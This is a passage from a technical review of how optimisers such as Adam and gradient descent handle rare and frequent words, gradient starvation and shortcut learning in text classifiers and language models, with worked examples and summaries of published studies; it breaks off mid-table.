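The calculation assumes that the word's gradient is exactly zero whenever it is absent, that the gaps between appearances are much longer than 1,000 steps, and that ε is negligible compared with √v. It also leaves out bias correction, which rescales m and v to correct for their starting at zero and matters much more at the beginning of training than later. If the word appears in the very first step and never again, bias correction reduces the total movement to about 6η. Setting β₂ to 0.95, a common choice for pretraining, also reduces the figure of 32 to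 about 6.

If the word returns sooner, v has decayed less, so each appearance moves the weight less. Each appearance moves the weight by about 25η for a word that appears every 1,000 steps, 10η for one that appears every 100 steps, and 3η for one that appears every 10 steps. Over the same number of steps, the more frequent word's weight still moves further. In 1,000 steps, a word in every batch moves its weight by 1,000η and a word in every hundredth batch by about 100η. As long as the gradients keep the same size and sign, Adam turns a hundredfold difference in frequency into roughly a tenfold difference in movement.

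Real gradients vary in sign because most words occur with both labels. Suppose we train on the 10,000 invented reviews in random batches of 32. While the weights are near zero, each weight's average movement per step is close to its average gradient divided by the square root of its average squared gradient. This ratio gives the middle column below.

| Word | Initial push under plain gradient descent | Initial movement per step under Adam | Final weight in a one-word classifier |
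|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 140 | 0.62η | 1.73 |
| movie | 60 | 0.09η | 0.04 |
| Nolan | 2.5 | 0.13η | no limit |

"Excellent" still comes first under Adam, but its lead over "Nolan" shrinks from a factor of 56 to 5. "Nolan" now ranks above "movie", whose positive and negative gradients mostly cancel. Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic ranked the words in the same order. For words with small z, the initial movement under Adam is approximately zη√(B/N), where B is the batch size.

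The weights of the roughly 500 unrelated words that were pure by chance at the same frequency also start by moving 0.13η each. Five of these words in one review would initially raise or lower its score as quickly as "excellent" does. However, since each appears in only five reviews, there is on average one such word for every four reviews, so five would rarely appear together. Even rarer words are more numerous, but their weights move more slowly.

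### What language models learn slowly

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest experimental evidence on how token frequency affects optimisers, in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. A language model learns to predict the next token, so each token in its vocabulary is a class, like "positive" or "negative" in sentiment analysis. Most of these classes are rare, but together they make up much of the text.

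In their main experiment, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text using either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches, or Adam. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each covered about 10% of the text. With SGD, the loss on the frequent groups fell, but the model made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps, its loss on the rarest group was higher than before training. With Adam, the loss fell in every group. The same pattern appeared on text held back from training.

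An experiment with images tested whether class frequency caused the gap between gradient descent and Adam. It used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes and about 5,000 images per class. The experimenters added 10,240 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a small barcode in the corner, so that half of the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. When trained on only the barcoded images, where all classes are equally rare, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps. Gradient descent could therefore learn the barcoded classes, but it failed when rare and frequent classes shared the same step size.

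Three other results help to explain why Adam does better:

- The difference also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so it does not depend on rare classes being missing from most batches.
- Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign, performed about as well as Adam on rare classes. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less.
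- Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency consistently helped, while weighting by one over the frequency sometimes did worse than ordinary SGD.

Imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent, however. In a linear model with nearly orthogonal inputs, which have almost nothing in common, gradient descent fitted the rare classes quickly too. In another small linear problem, it eventually learned the rarest classes, but their loss took about 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value.

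Kunstner and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified case, in which all examples of a class have the same input and different classes have entirely separate inputs. If class k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data, then under gradient descent with very small steps its loss after time t is of order 1/(πₖt), so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on πₖ. The theorem says this loss is of order e^(−ct), where c is the number of classes, but the equations in the proof imply e^(−2t), because the weight for the correct class rises at rate 1 while the others fall at rate 1.

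This simplified case also describes a pure word in a sentiment classifier, because each input occurs with only one class. In the one-word classifier, the loss on a Nolan review late in training is indeed about 1/(πt), where π is 5/10,000 and t is the number of steps times the step size. But the experiments concern words that the model has to predict. Kunstner and colleagues note that the words a model reads are also very unevenly distributed, and suggest that this could slow the learning of rare words' embeddings under gradient descent, but they did not test this. A sentiment classifier with two equally common labels has no rare classes, so the frequency that matters for shortcut learning is that of the input words.

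### Rare words as inputs

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a very simple model that predicts the next word from the current word alone and has one weight for every pair of words. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηπ, where η is the learning rate and π is the frequency of the current word. The frequency of the predicted word affects only the best value.

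The most frequent word limits the step size, because too large a step makes its weights unstable. Kunstner and Bach set the step size to one over that word's frequency. Under Zipf's law, each step then multiplies the distance between the weights for the word at rank k and their best values by 1 − 1/k. The weights cover 90% of the initial distance after about 2.3 × k steps, which is about 23 steps for the tenth most common word and 23,000 for the ten-thousandth.

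Sign descent does much better on such data. For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, their formulas imply that removing 90% of the avoidable loss takes roughly 5,700 steps of gradient descent but only about 200 of sign descent. On real web text, the number of steps grew with the vocabulary about as the formulas predict. The advantage depends on the word distribution, though. If frequencies fall off faster than under Zipf's law, so that common words account for most of the loss, gradient descent needs nearly the same number of steps at any vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs more steps for larger vocabularies.

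These results assume that every step uses the whole dataset. Even the rarest word then has a gradient at each step, and sign descent moves its weights as far as any others. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, however. When an input word is missing from a batch, its weights have zero gradient, and Adam moves them only for a few steps after each appearance of the word. In practice, Adam therefore probably updates the weights of rare and frequent input words less evenly than the whole-dataset analysis of sign descent suggests.

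Adam can make a model underestimate the probability of rare words. The model always gives an absent word some probability, so each training step without the word lowers its score slightly, and each appearance raises it. In plain gradient descent, these changes balance when the predicted probability matches the word's true frequency. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam upsets this balance. Adam takes smaller steps when its running average of squared gradients is larger. This average is largest just after the word appears, which shrinks the upward step, and it fades until the next appearance, which enlarges the downward steps.

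The size of the effect depends on κ, the average gap between a word's appearances multiplied by 1 − β₂. Kar derives that, for a simplified version of Adam and a word that appears at regular intervals, the predicted probability settles at κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times the true frequency. This is 77% when κ is 1 and 3% when κ is 10. In a small language model trained on artificial data, rare tokens typically received about 7% of the probability that would match their frequency when β₂ was 0.95, and 94% when it was 0.999. The work is a single-author preprint with small synthetic tests, and Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models. But it shows that the boost calculated for an isolated input word does not carry over to a word in the output layer, where the gradient is never exactly zero.

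### The timing of rare tokens in pretraining

Large models still seem to learn frequent tokens before rare ones, despite Adam's larger steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using Adam with β₂ = 0.95. They tracked the model's loss on individual tokens in held-out text. The loss on a given token usually stayed high for a while, fell over a fairly short period and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each trajectory and took its midpoint as the time the model learned the token. When they grouped tokens by frequency in the training corpus, they found that the model learned more frequent tokens earlier on average. The trend held over the whole range despite small fluctuations, and the model learned rare tokens substantially later.

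This is evidence about the order in which the model learned tokens during pretraining, but it does not isolate the effect of frequency. The model also learned tokens later if predicting them required a long context, or if they came from code or reasoning problems. Such texts may contain more rare tokens. Separating these causes would require comparing rare and frequent tokens that are equally hard to predict from their context.

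Unequal practice on rare and frequent words can still affect a model after training. In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) tested small models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They compared accuracy on pairs where the grammatical sentence had the more frequent words with accuracy on pairs where it had the rarer ones. For standard models, the difference was up to 13.7 percentage points, which suggests that the models relied partly on word frequency when judging grammar.

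Words that are rare in pretraining get less training there, but this is probably not a problem for "Nolan", which is rare only in the fine-tuning set. When fine-tuning begins, the model is likely to represent it already as a surname, and perhaps as that of a film director.

### When a word has no weight of its own

In a bag-of-words classifier, each word has one weight of its own. The closest equivalent in a transformer, the neural network behind most current language models, is the word's embedding. If fine-tuning adjusts the embeddings and the model outputs only a label, an absent word's embedding has zero gradient, and the calculation for Adam applies to each number in it. Learning rates for fine-tuning a whole model are often around 0.00002, so one isolated appearance would move each number by about 0.0006. Each change is very small, but even a small model such as GPT-2 Small has 768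 of these numbers per token, and they can all move in directions that lower the loss.

Tokenisers often split rare words into pieces that also occur in other words. A rare name may then have no embedding of its own, and training on unrelated words that share its pieces changes how the model represents it.

The more important difference is that a word also acts through weights that it shares with all other words. We can see the effect in a classifier that represents each word j by a fixed vector eⱼ and learns a single vector u, so that the word's weight is the inner product u · eⱼ. If u starts at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives word j the weight

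η Σₖ gₖ(eₖ · eⱼ),

where gₖ is the initial push on word k, half the difference between its positive and negative counts. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and the vector for "Nolan" has an inner product of 0.3 with those of 100 other directors, each of whom also appears in five positive reviews and no negative ones. The weight of "Nolan" then gets 2.5η from his own reviews and 75η from those of the other directors. It would be almost as large if the training set never mentioned him. What matters here is less how often a word occurs than how often similar words occur with the same label.

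Sharing also removes most of the boost that Adam gives to rare words. Nearly every batch contributes to the gradient of each number in u, so the average of squared gradients never fades to zero, and Adam does not enlarge the update on the step where "Nolan" appears. This may be less true in deep networks, because some internal weights could respond mainly to one rare feature. Kunstner and colleagues speculate that a feature's frequency could affect the gradients of intermediate layers in this way, but they did not measure it.

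LoRA relies even more on shared weights. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, normally in the attention layers and often in other internal layers too. Attention layers combine information from different tokens. The embeddings usually stay frozen, so no trainable weight belongs to a single rare word. If the model learns to treat "Nolan" as a sign of praise, it does so by changing how its shared layers process the name, and those changes can also affect similar names that were not in the fine-tuning data.

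## How one feature keeps a model from learning another

In real text, several words often predict the same label, and training adjusts all their weights in response to the same error. If a shortcut already gives the right answer, little error remains and the weights of the other words barely change. A model can therefore fail to learn the intended feature even though it appears throughout the training data.

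### Less error, smaller gradients

The loss in the previous section is cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to a text's score is p − y, which has size 0.5 at the start of training. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the size falls to 0.01. It then takes fifty such texts to change a word's weight as much as one text did at the start.

Suppose every positive review contains one word of praise and three copies of a meaningless word, while every negative review contains one word of criticism and three copies of another meaningless word. A classifier scores each review by adding up the weights of its words, counting a word's weight each time the word occurs. The gradient for a meaningless word is three times that for a meaningful word, so its weight grows three times as fast. That weight is also counted three times, so the meaningless word supplies nine tenths of the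 score.

When the predicted probability reaches 99%, a positive review scores 4.6, with 4.1 coming from the meaningless word and 0.5 from the genuine word. If a test review combines the word of praise with the other meaningless word, the classifier gives the right label a probability of about 2.5%. Without the meaningless words, the same amount of training would have raised the genuine word's weight to 2.2. Training ten times as long would raise that weight to 4.6 without the meaningless words, but only to 0.7 with them.

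Exceptions to the shortcut leave a gradient for learning other features. If a shortcut is right in 90% of reviews, a model that relies on it alone does best by predicting the label it indicates with probability 0.9. The gradient then has size 0.1 on ordinary reviews and 0.9 on the exceptions. For the shortcut's own weight, the two groups cancel out, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. For a genuine feature that always agrees with the label, they add up to an average gradient of 0.18 per review, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If only 1% of reviews are exceptions, the average falls to 0.02.

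A shortcut can reduce the gradient on other features only in texts that contain it, which limits the effect of a single rare word. Even if "Nolan" perfectly predicted the label of its five invented reviews, at least 395 of the 400 reviews containing "excellent" would contribute as much gradient to that word as before. Frequent words are more likely to reduce the gradient on a rare word than the other way around. As the previous section calculated, other words of praise can cut the gradient on "Nolan" from 2.5 to 0.25. Many rare shortcuts together could still have a large effect.

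### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that rare words dominate.

Their proof about frequency concerns how fast the network learns, and it relies on strong assumptions. The network has one hidden layer, and inputs from different classes initially activate different parts of it. In the simplest case, where each class consists of one repeated input, a class with 90% of the data reaches a given level of confidence about nine times as fast as a class with 10%. Larger inputs also speed up learning, much as the three copies did in the example above.

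Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define starvation more generally, in terms of a feature's strength. They study very wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with their weights during training. Here, a feature is one of the main independent directions in which the training examples push the weights. Its strength s measures how strongly the examples push in that direction, and its response z measures how much the trained network uses the feature. Feature i starves feature j if increasing sᵢ² lowers zⱼ at the end of training.

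A theorem shows that when two features contribute to the same training examples, the stronger one reduces how much a model learns of the weaker one. The theorem applies to classification with two classes and two slightly overlapping features, trained using cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. Because the proof also approximates the training equations, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a real model.

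Pezeshki and colleagues showed this effect in an ordinary small network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When only a curved boundary could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation and a switch to Adam did not change this.

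Adam would not solve the problem in the word-counting example either. It would move the weights of the genuine and meaningless words about equally, but the meaningless word would still supply three quarters of the score because it occurs three times. Pezeshki and colleagues propose another remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores instead of large weights. In their theory, this stops strong features from interfering with weak ones. But it cannot help when two words always occur together, because the meaningless word supplies nine tenths of the score however large the score is.

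Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is genuine, it keeps the model from learning weaker features that would only cause overfitting. Words like "Nolan", which look predictive because of five reviews, are obvious candidates for such weaker features.

### Preferring the shortcut to a feature that always works

Ordinary training can lead a model to rely more on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong than on a feature that is always right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their linear task has a shortcut that usually agrees with the label, a stable feature that always does, and random noise. They multiply the shortcut by a constant, which enlarges its gradients.

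The trained model used the shortcut for examples where the shortcut gave the correct label and memorised the exceptions. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation had not stalled. Puli and colleagues prove that the preference for the shortcut comes from the kind of solution that gradient descent approaches. When many linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly, cross-entropy training tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a score of at least 1 towards its correct label.

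An invented dataset shows why this favours the shortcut. It has 1,000 examples, ten of them exceptions, and its shortcut is ten times as large as the stable feature. Each example also has its own noise, with a squared length of 1,000 and no overlap with the noise of the others. In the maximum-margin solution, the shortcut supplies 0.92 of an ordinary example's score of 1, and the stable feature only 0.05. For the exceptions, memorised noise supplies 1.88 to outweigh the shortcut. The squared weights add up to about 0.05, compared with 1 for a classifier that used only the stable feature.

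In text, rare words could take the place of the noise. A word that occurs in only one review can correct that review's score without affecting any other. This is only an analogy, but it suggests a different role for rare words, which is to help a model memorise the exceptions to a frequent shortcut.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's theory, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) inevitably favours more available features, sometimes over more predictive ones, whereas a linear model has no such bias.

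This seems to conflict with the linear result of Puli and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. If a linear model has only one best set of weights, making a feature ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller. Scale matters when many classifiers fit the data perfectly. A fine-tuned language model normally has far more weights than training examples, so I expect availability to matter there too.

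The experiments on realistic data used image models. Hermann and colleagues found that these models relied on irrelevant features more than the statistics alone would justify. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so availability and correlation are hard to separate in practice. When an image dataset contained several shortcuts, the measure failed to identify one that the model learned later. A word's availability presumably depends partly on how well the pretrained model represents it, which would favour words that were common in pretraining.

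### The order of learning in an XOR task

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a theorem about a case where the intended feature is harder to compute than the shortcut. The intended feature is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Schwartz and Stanovsky's phrases "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good" have this structure, since no single word in them predicts the label. If nearly all the positive phrases appeared with one director's name and nearly all the negative ones with another's, the name alone would predict the label.

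In the formal version, each example has d inputs that are either 1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two inputs differ and negative if they are the same. The third input is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples, and the rest are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent on fresh batches. They prove that learning goes through these phases:

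- In a very short opening phase, the two layers come to agree on the direction of the shortcut.
- The shortcut then grows exponentially until the network's predictions depend on it almost entirely. The XOR feature can also grow exponentially at this stage, but it starts from far behind.
- For the rest of training, the network is confident on most examples, so their gradients shrink. This slows the growth of the shortcut and strongly suppresses that of the XOR feature.

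At the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and close to 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The full theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. It also requires a small starting scale, a wide enough network and large batches. The lasting suppression of the XOR feature depends on exceptions becoming this rare, although the shortcut dominates early in training even if they don't.

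When the share of exceptions is fixed, the evidence comes from simulations and a proof for a simplified model of one neuron. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned XOR if there were enough exceptions, and several neurons began learning it around step 500. The network also kept the shortcut, with some neurons responding mainly to XOR and others mainly to the shortcut.

In the one-neuron model, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the average push that remained on a genuine feature in the earlier example (0.18 for 10% exceptions). If the XOR feature starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 400 with 0.1%. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) training steps. Even a few exceptions can therefore be enough for the XOR feature to overtake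 the shortcut in this simplified model, but training may stop long before that happens.

The shortcut in this task appears in every example, so the theorem applies much better to a word inserted throughout a dataset than to one that stays rare.

### When a strong shortcut seems to help

Another result appears to point the other way. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to tell whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and Chou and Hoang varied how often this matched the correct answer.

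A run counted as successful if, at any check during training, it reached 100% accuracy on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of successful runs out of 30. An attention head is a component that collects information from other positions in the sequence.

| Transformer | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
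| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in two-layer models to shortcut saturation. A strong shortcut quickly makes the loss on most examples very small, so their gradients almost vanish. The exceptions, which the model still gets wrong, have much larger gradients. According to this explanation, a two-layer model can use these exceptions to learn the intended rule, while a one-layer model lacks the capacity for both rules. With 50% agreement, the shortcut carries no information, so saturation does not occur.

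Chou and Hoang's gradient measurements provide only weak support for this. At 90% agreement, the average gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as that from ordinary examples in the one-layer, one-head model, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head model. But we should expect a ratio of about 9 in any model that has stopped improving. The total gradients of the two groups must then cancel out, and since ordinary examples are nine times as numerous, the average gradient from exceptions must be nine times as large. In the one-layer model, the two gradients did point in almost exactly opposite directions. The higher ratio in the two-layer model comes from the end of training, when most runs had already succeeded, so it may be a result of learning the rule. They describe the evidence as correlational.

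Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Both the shortcut and the sum require a model to tell odd numbers from even ones. At 50% agreement, the largest number doesn't help predict the answer, so the model has no easy way to start learning this distinction. Measurements inside the two-layer, two-head model fit this explanation. When its shortcut circuit was strongest, it scored 0.80 at 90% agreement and 0.29 at 50% on a measure of how well it encoded odd and even, out of a possible 0.87. This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer model reached 0.74 and still failed. But the explanation does make the result less relevant to a word like "Nolan", because recognising a director's name does not help a model understand praise.

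The effect of imbalance also appeared when the shortcut was the first number in the sequence, and in versions with three possible answers. A second layer helped less consistently. In one three-answer task, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. When Chou and Hoang used only the numbers 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs even at 50% agreement. With stronger regularisation, 15 of the 21 runs that had succeeded at 90% agreement later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

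The two 2026 results are compatible. Both show that a model that has learned the shortcut can eventually learn the intended rule from exceptions. They differ on whether a stronger shortcut helps, probably because LaBonte and Muthukumar's network can learn XOR without a shortcut, while the largest of Chou and Hoang's models failed in all 30 balanced-data runs in the table. Removing a shortcut is therefore unlikely to hurt a model that can learn the intended task without it.

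### Which feature a language model picks

These theories mostly describe networks that start with random weights. A pretrained model may already represent the intended feature, in which case fine-tuning could damage that feature or leave it intact but unused.

Experiments found that shortcuts harm image models too. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, such as a small digit in the corner that indicated the class. The two networks shared some layers so that the experiment could measure how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors caused by the shortcut. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while later layers mostly lost features that were useful on clean images. No single block of layers accounted for all the extra errors.

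The closest evidence for language models is an informal 2026 study of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. It examined what happens when two features predict the training labels equally well. For example, the author fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, without saying whether language or code was the intended feature. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the texts by language.

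The study covered 37 features, including writing style, lying and single inserted words. These formed 663 usable pairs, and training on both ways of matching the features in each pair gave 1,326 contests. The results were used to give each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores estimated how firmly the model would follow one feature over the other. When a pair was left out of the calculation, the scores still correctly predicted which feature the model would follow in 92.4% of fine-tuned pairs. The strongest features included language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, while the weakest included lying, harmful advice and sycophancy.

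The study also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations. Which feature a probe relied on depended mostly on how much each feature changed the average activation over the passage. This change was a worse predictor for fine-tuning, where many inserted triggers were much stronger than it suggested. The triggers included the word "walnut", the invented word "vornetic" and a random string, each inserted once per passage. Fine-tuning may be able to direct attention to a cue in one place, while averaging over a whole passage dilutes it. "Vornetic" is rare in ordinary text but was frequent in the fine-tuning set, so its strength is weak evidence about words that occur in only a few training texts.

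Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually made the model rely on it more, even when the model had been favouring another feature. The same instruction barely affected the probes. This suggests that the less favoured feature was often still available to the model, and that the training data hadn't established which feature to use. But prompting did not always help, and the model relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them.

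Exceptions to the stronger feature also helped. With one of the two missing combinations added to the training data and labeled by the weaker feature, the model classified the other combination by that feature in 69% of cases. It generally failed to do so when one feature was much stronger than the other. This fits the gradient argument, because the stronger feature predicts the wrong label for the added texts.

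Assigning each feature a single strength does not fully explain which one a model learns. A model trained to tell confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained to tell confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Features of similar strength also made training unstable, and in about 40% of those fine-tuning runs the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every text.

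An AI system ran most of the experiments, other language models wrote and labelled the passages, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account was right at around 80%. The author worried most about the quality of the generated passages, which had only been spot-checked.

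## Shortcuts that real training data has taught language models

Researchers deliberately built most of the shortcuts in the last section. Ordinary training data also contains unintended shortcuts, which often come from the habits of the people who wrote or assembled it. Most of the known ones are frequent words or recurring formats. However, few studies checked whether rarer cues matter as much, and some recent cases in chat models involve cues that were rare in the fine-tuning set.

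### Early findings on inference and argument

The best-known case comes from natural language inference. For SNLI and a later dataset, MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Three of the best inference models of the time also did much worse on the examples this classifier got wrong. On SNLI, the strongest scored 72.7% on those examples and 93.4% on the rest.

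The cues were mostly words. Workers added negation to contradictions and often used general terms such as "animal" in entailments. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by PMI after adding 100 to every count, which keeps rare words off the list, as Monroe and colleagues' imaginary occurrences did. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the top words were not very frequent. The five highest-ranked contradiction words in SNLI each appeared in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, but SNLI has roughly 180,000 contradictions, so even 0.1% is about 180 sentences.

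Researchers designed later datasets to avoid such cues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses meant to fool existing models. Models given only the hypothesis do poorly on this benchmark, but in its last two rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on the benchmark's data scored only slightly better with the premise (about 43%) than without it (about 42%).

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task that gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. Only one of the two warrants contained "not" in 64% of the dataset, and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. Most of the other single-word cues were also common words, such as "is", "do" and "are".

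BERT still reached 71% in its best run when it saw only the warrants. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every cue in the warrants pointed equally often to both answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. The word "not" can't fully explain BERT's results on the original test set, because it pointed to the correct answer there only 52% of the time. BERT must have combined many weaker cues, and Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

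### Do models prefer the most frequent cues?

The main evidence for the 2022 review's view that models concentrate on very common words comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and a smaller version of it, DistilBERT, on MultiNLI and FEVER. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

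Du and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by LMI, separately for each label, and called the top 5% the head of the distribution. These were mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. They then used integrated gradients to find which words mattered most to BERT's prediction for each training text. For each text, they moved in 50 equal steps from a blank input, in which every word's vector is zero, to the real input. At each step, they computed the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each word's vector. Multiplying a word's average gradient by its vector gives the word's contribution, which they reduced to a single non-negative number.

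The first two rows of the table give the share of texts in which at least one of the most important words was in the head. The last two give estimates of the share expected by chance.

| | Most important word | Any of the top two | Any of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Words drawn evenly from the vocabulary | 5% | 10% | 14% |
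| Words drawn at random from the text | 24–48% | 42–73% | 56–86% |

Du and colleagues concluded that models strongly prefer words in the head, but they gave no chance rate. That rate should be higher than 5%, the head's share of the vocabulary, because the texts given to a model consist mostly of frequent words. LMI ranks frequent words higher, so they fill the head even if they are only weakly associated with a label, like "movie" in the earlier example. The 25.3% is high compared with 5%, but it may not be high compared with the rate expected for real texts.

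The last row is a rough estimate based on Zipf's law. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the most frequent 5% make up about 72% of all text. Each of these words leans towards one or two of the three labels unless it is perfectly neutral, so the head for any one label should cover a third to two thirds of that 72%, or 24% to 48% of the text. On this estimate, the MultiNLI figures are about what random picks would give, and the FEVER figures are lower. If Du and colleagues compared each text with the heads of all three labels together, the chance rate would be even higher.

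Much of the finding therefore follows from the choice of LMI. The important words were often frequent, but so are most words in any text. A fairer test would compare the most important words with others from the same text, or compare equally frequent words that differ in purity.

Another limitation is that Du and colleagues computed the attributions only for the layers they had added on top of BERT. By that point, BERT has already mixed information from the whole text into each word's vector, so a high score for "only" may partly reflect the words around it. They also found that the most important word was usually in the part of the input that annotators had written. In MultiNLI, it was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. Chance can't explain this, because premises are usually longer than hypotheses. But a high score for a hypothesis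 word doesn't mean that the model ignored the premise, since that word's vector also contains information from the premise.

An important head word is not always a shortcut. In one example from Du and colleagues, the premise mentions increasing national saving to 19 and the hypothesis puts it at 18. The model wrongly predicted entailment, and they blame the number 18, which had a high attribution. But a careful reader would also look at that number, because it makes the hypothesis false.

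### Easy examples first

Du and colleagues also argued that models learn shortcuts very early. They gave each training text a shortcut score between 0 and 1, based on whether one of its two most important words was in the head and on how similar its attributions were after one pass through the data and at the end of training. The similarity counted as zero if the prediction changed between those two points. They then split the MultiNLI training set into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. Training BERT on the high-scoring half quickly improved validation accuracy, but continuing on the low-scoring half reduced it.

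This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score favours texts that the model handled the same way early and late in training, and we would expect such texts to be learnable early. The validation data also contained the same correlations as the training data. Du and colleagues froze BERT's own weights during the first pass, so the experiment seems to show how quickly the added layers learn, not how quickly BERT does.

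They used the same score in a training method called LTGR, short for Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer. It works as follows:

1. Train a model normally. This is the teacher.
2. Raise each of the teacher's predicted probabilities to the power 1 − b and rescale them to add up to 1. If the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, a text with b = 0.5 gets 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. With b = 1, each label gets a third.
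3. Train a second model of the same design, the student, giving these softened probabilities a weight of 0.8 and the true labels a weight of 0.2.

The student is therefore trained to be less confident about texts with a strong shortcut. The table shows the accuracy of BERT trained on MultiNLI. "Hard" is the part of the test data that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier got wrong, and HANS consists of artificial sentence pairs meant to catch models that rely on word overlap. For the third row, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores among the texts. The last row shows product of experts, an existing method that trains the main model together with one that has learned only the bias.

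| Training | MultiNLI | Hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
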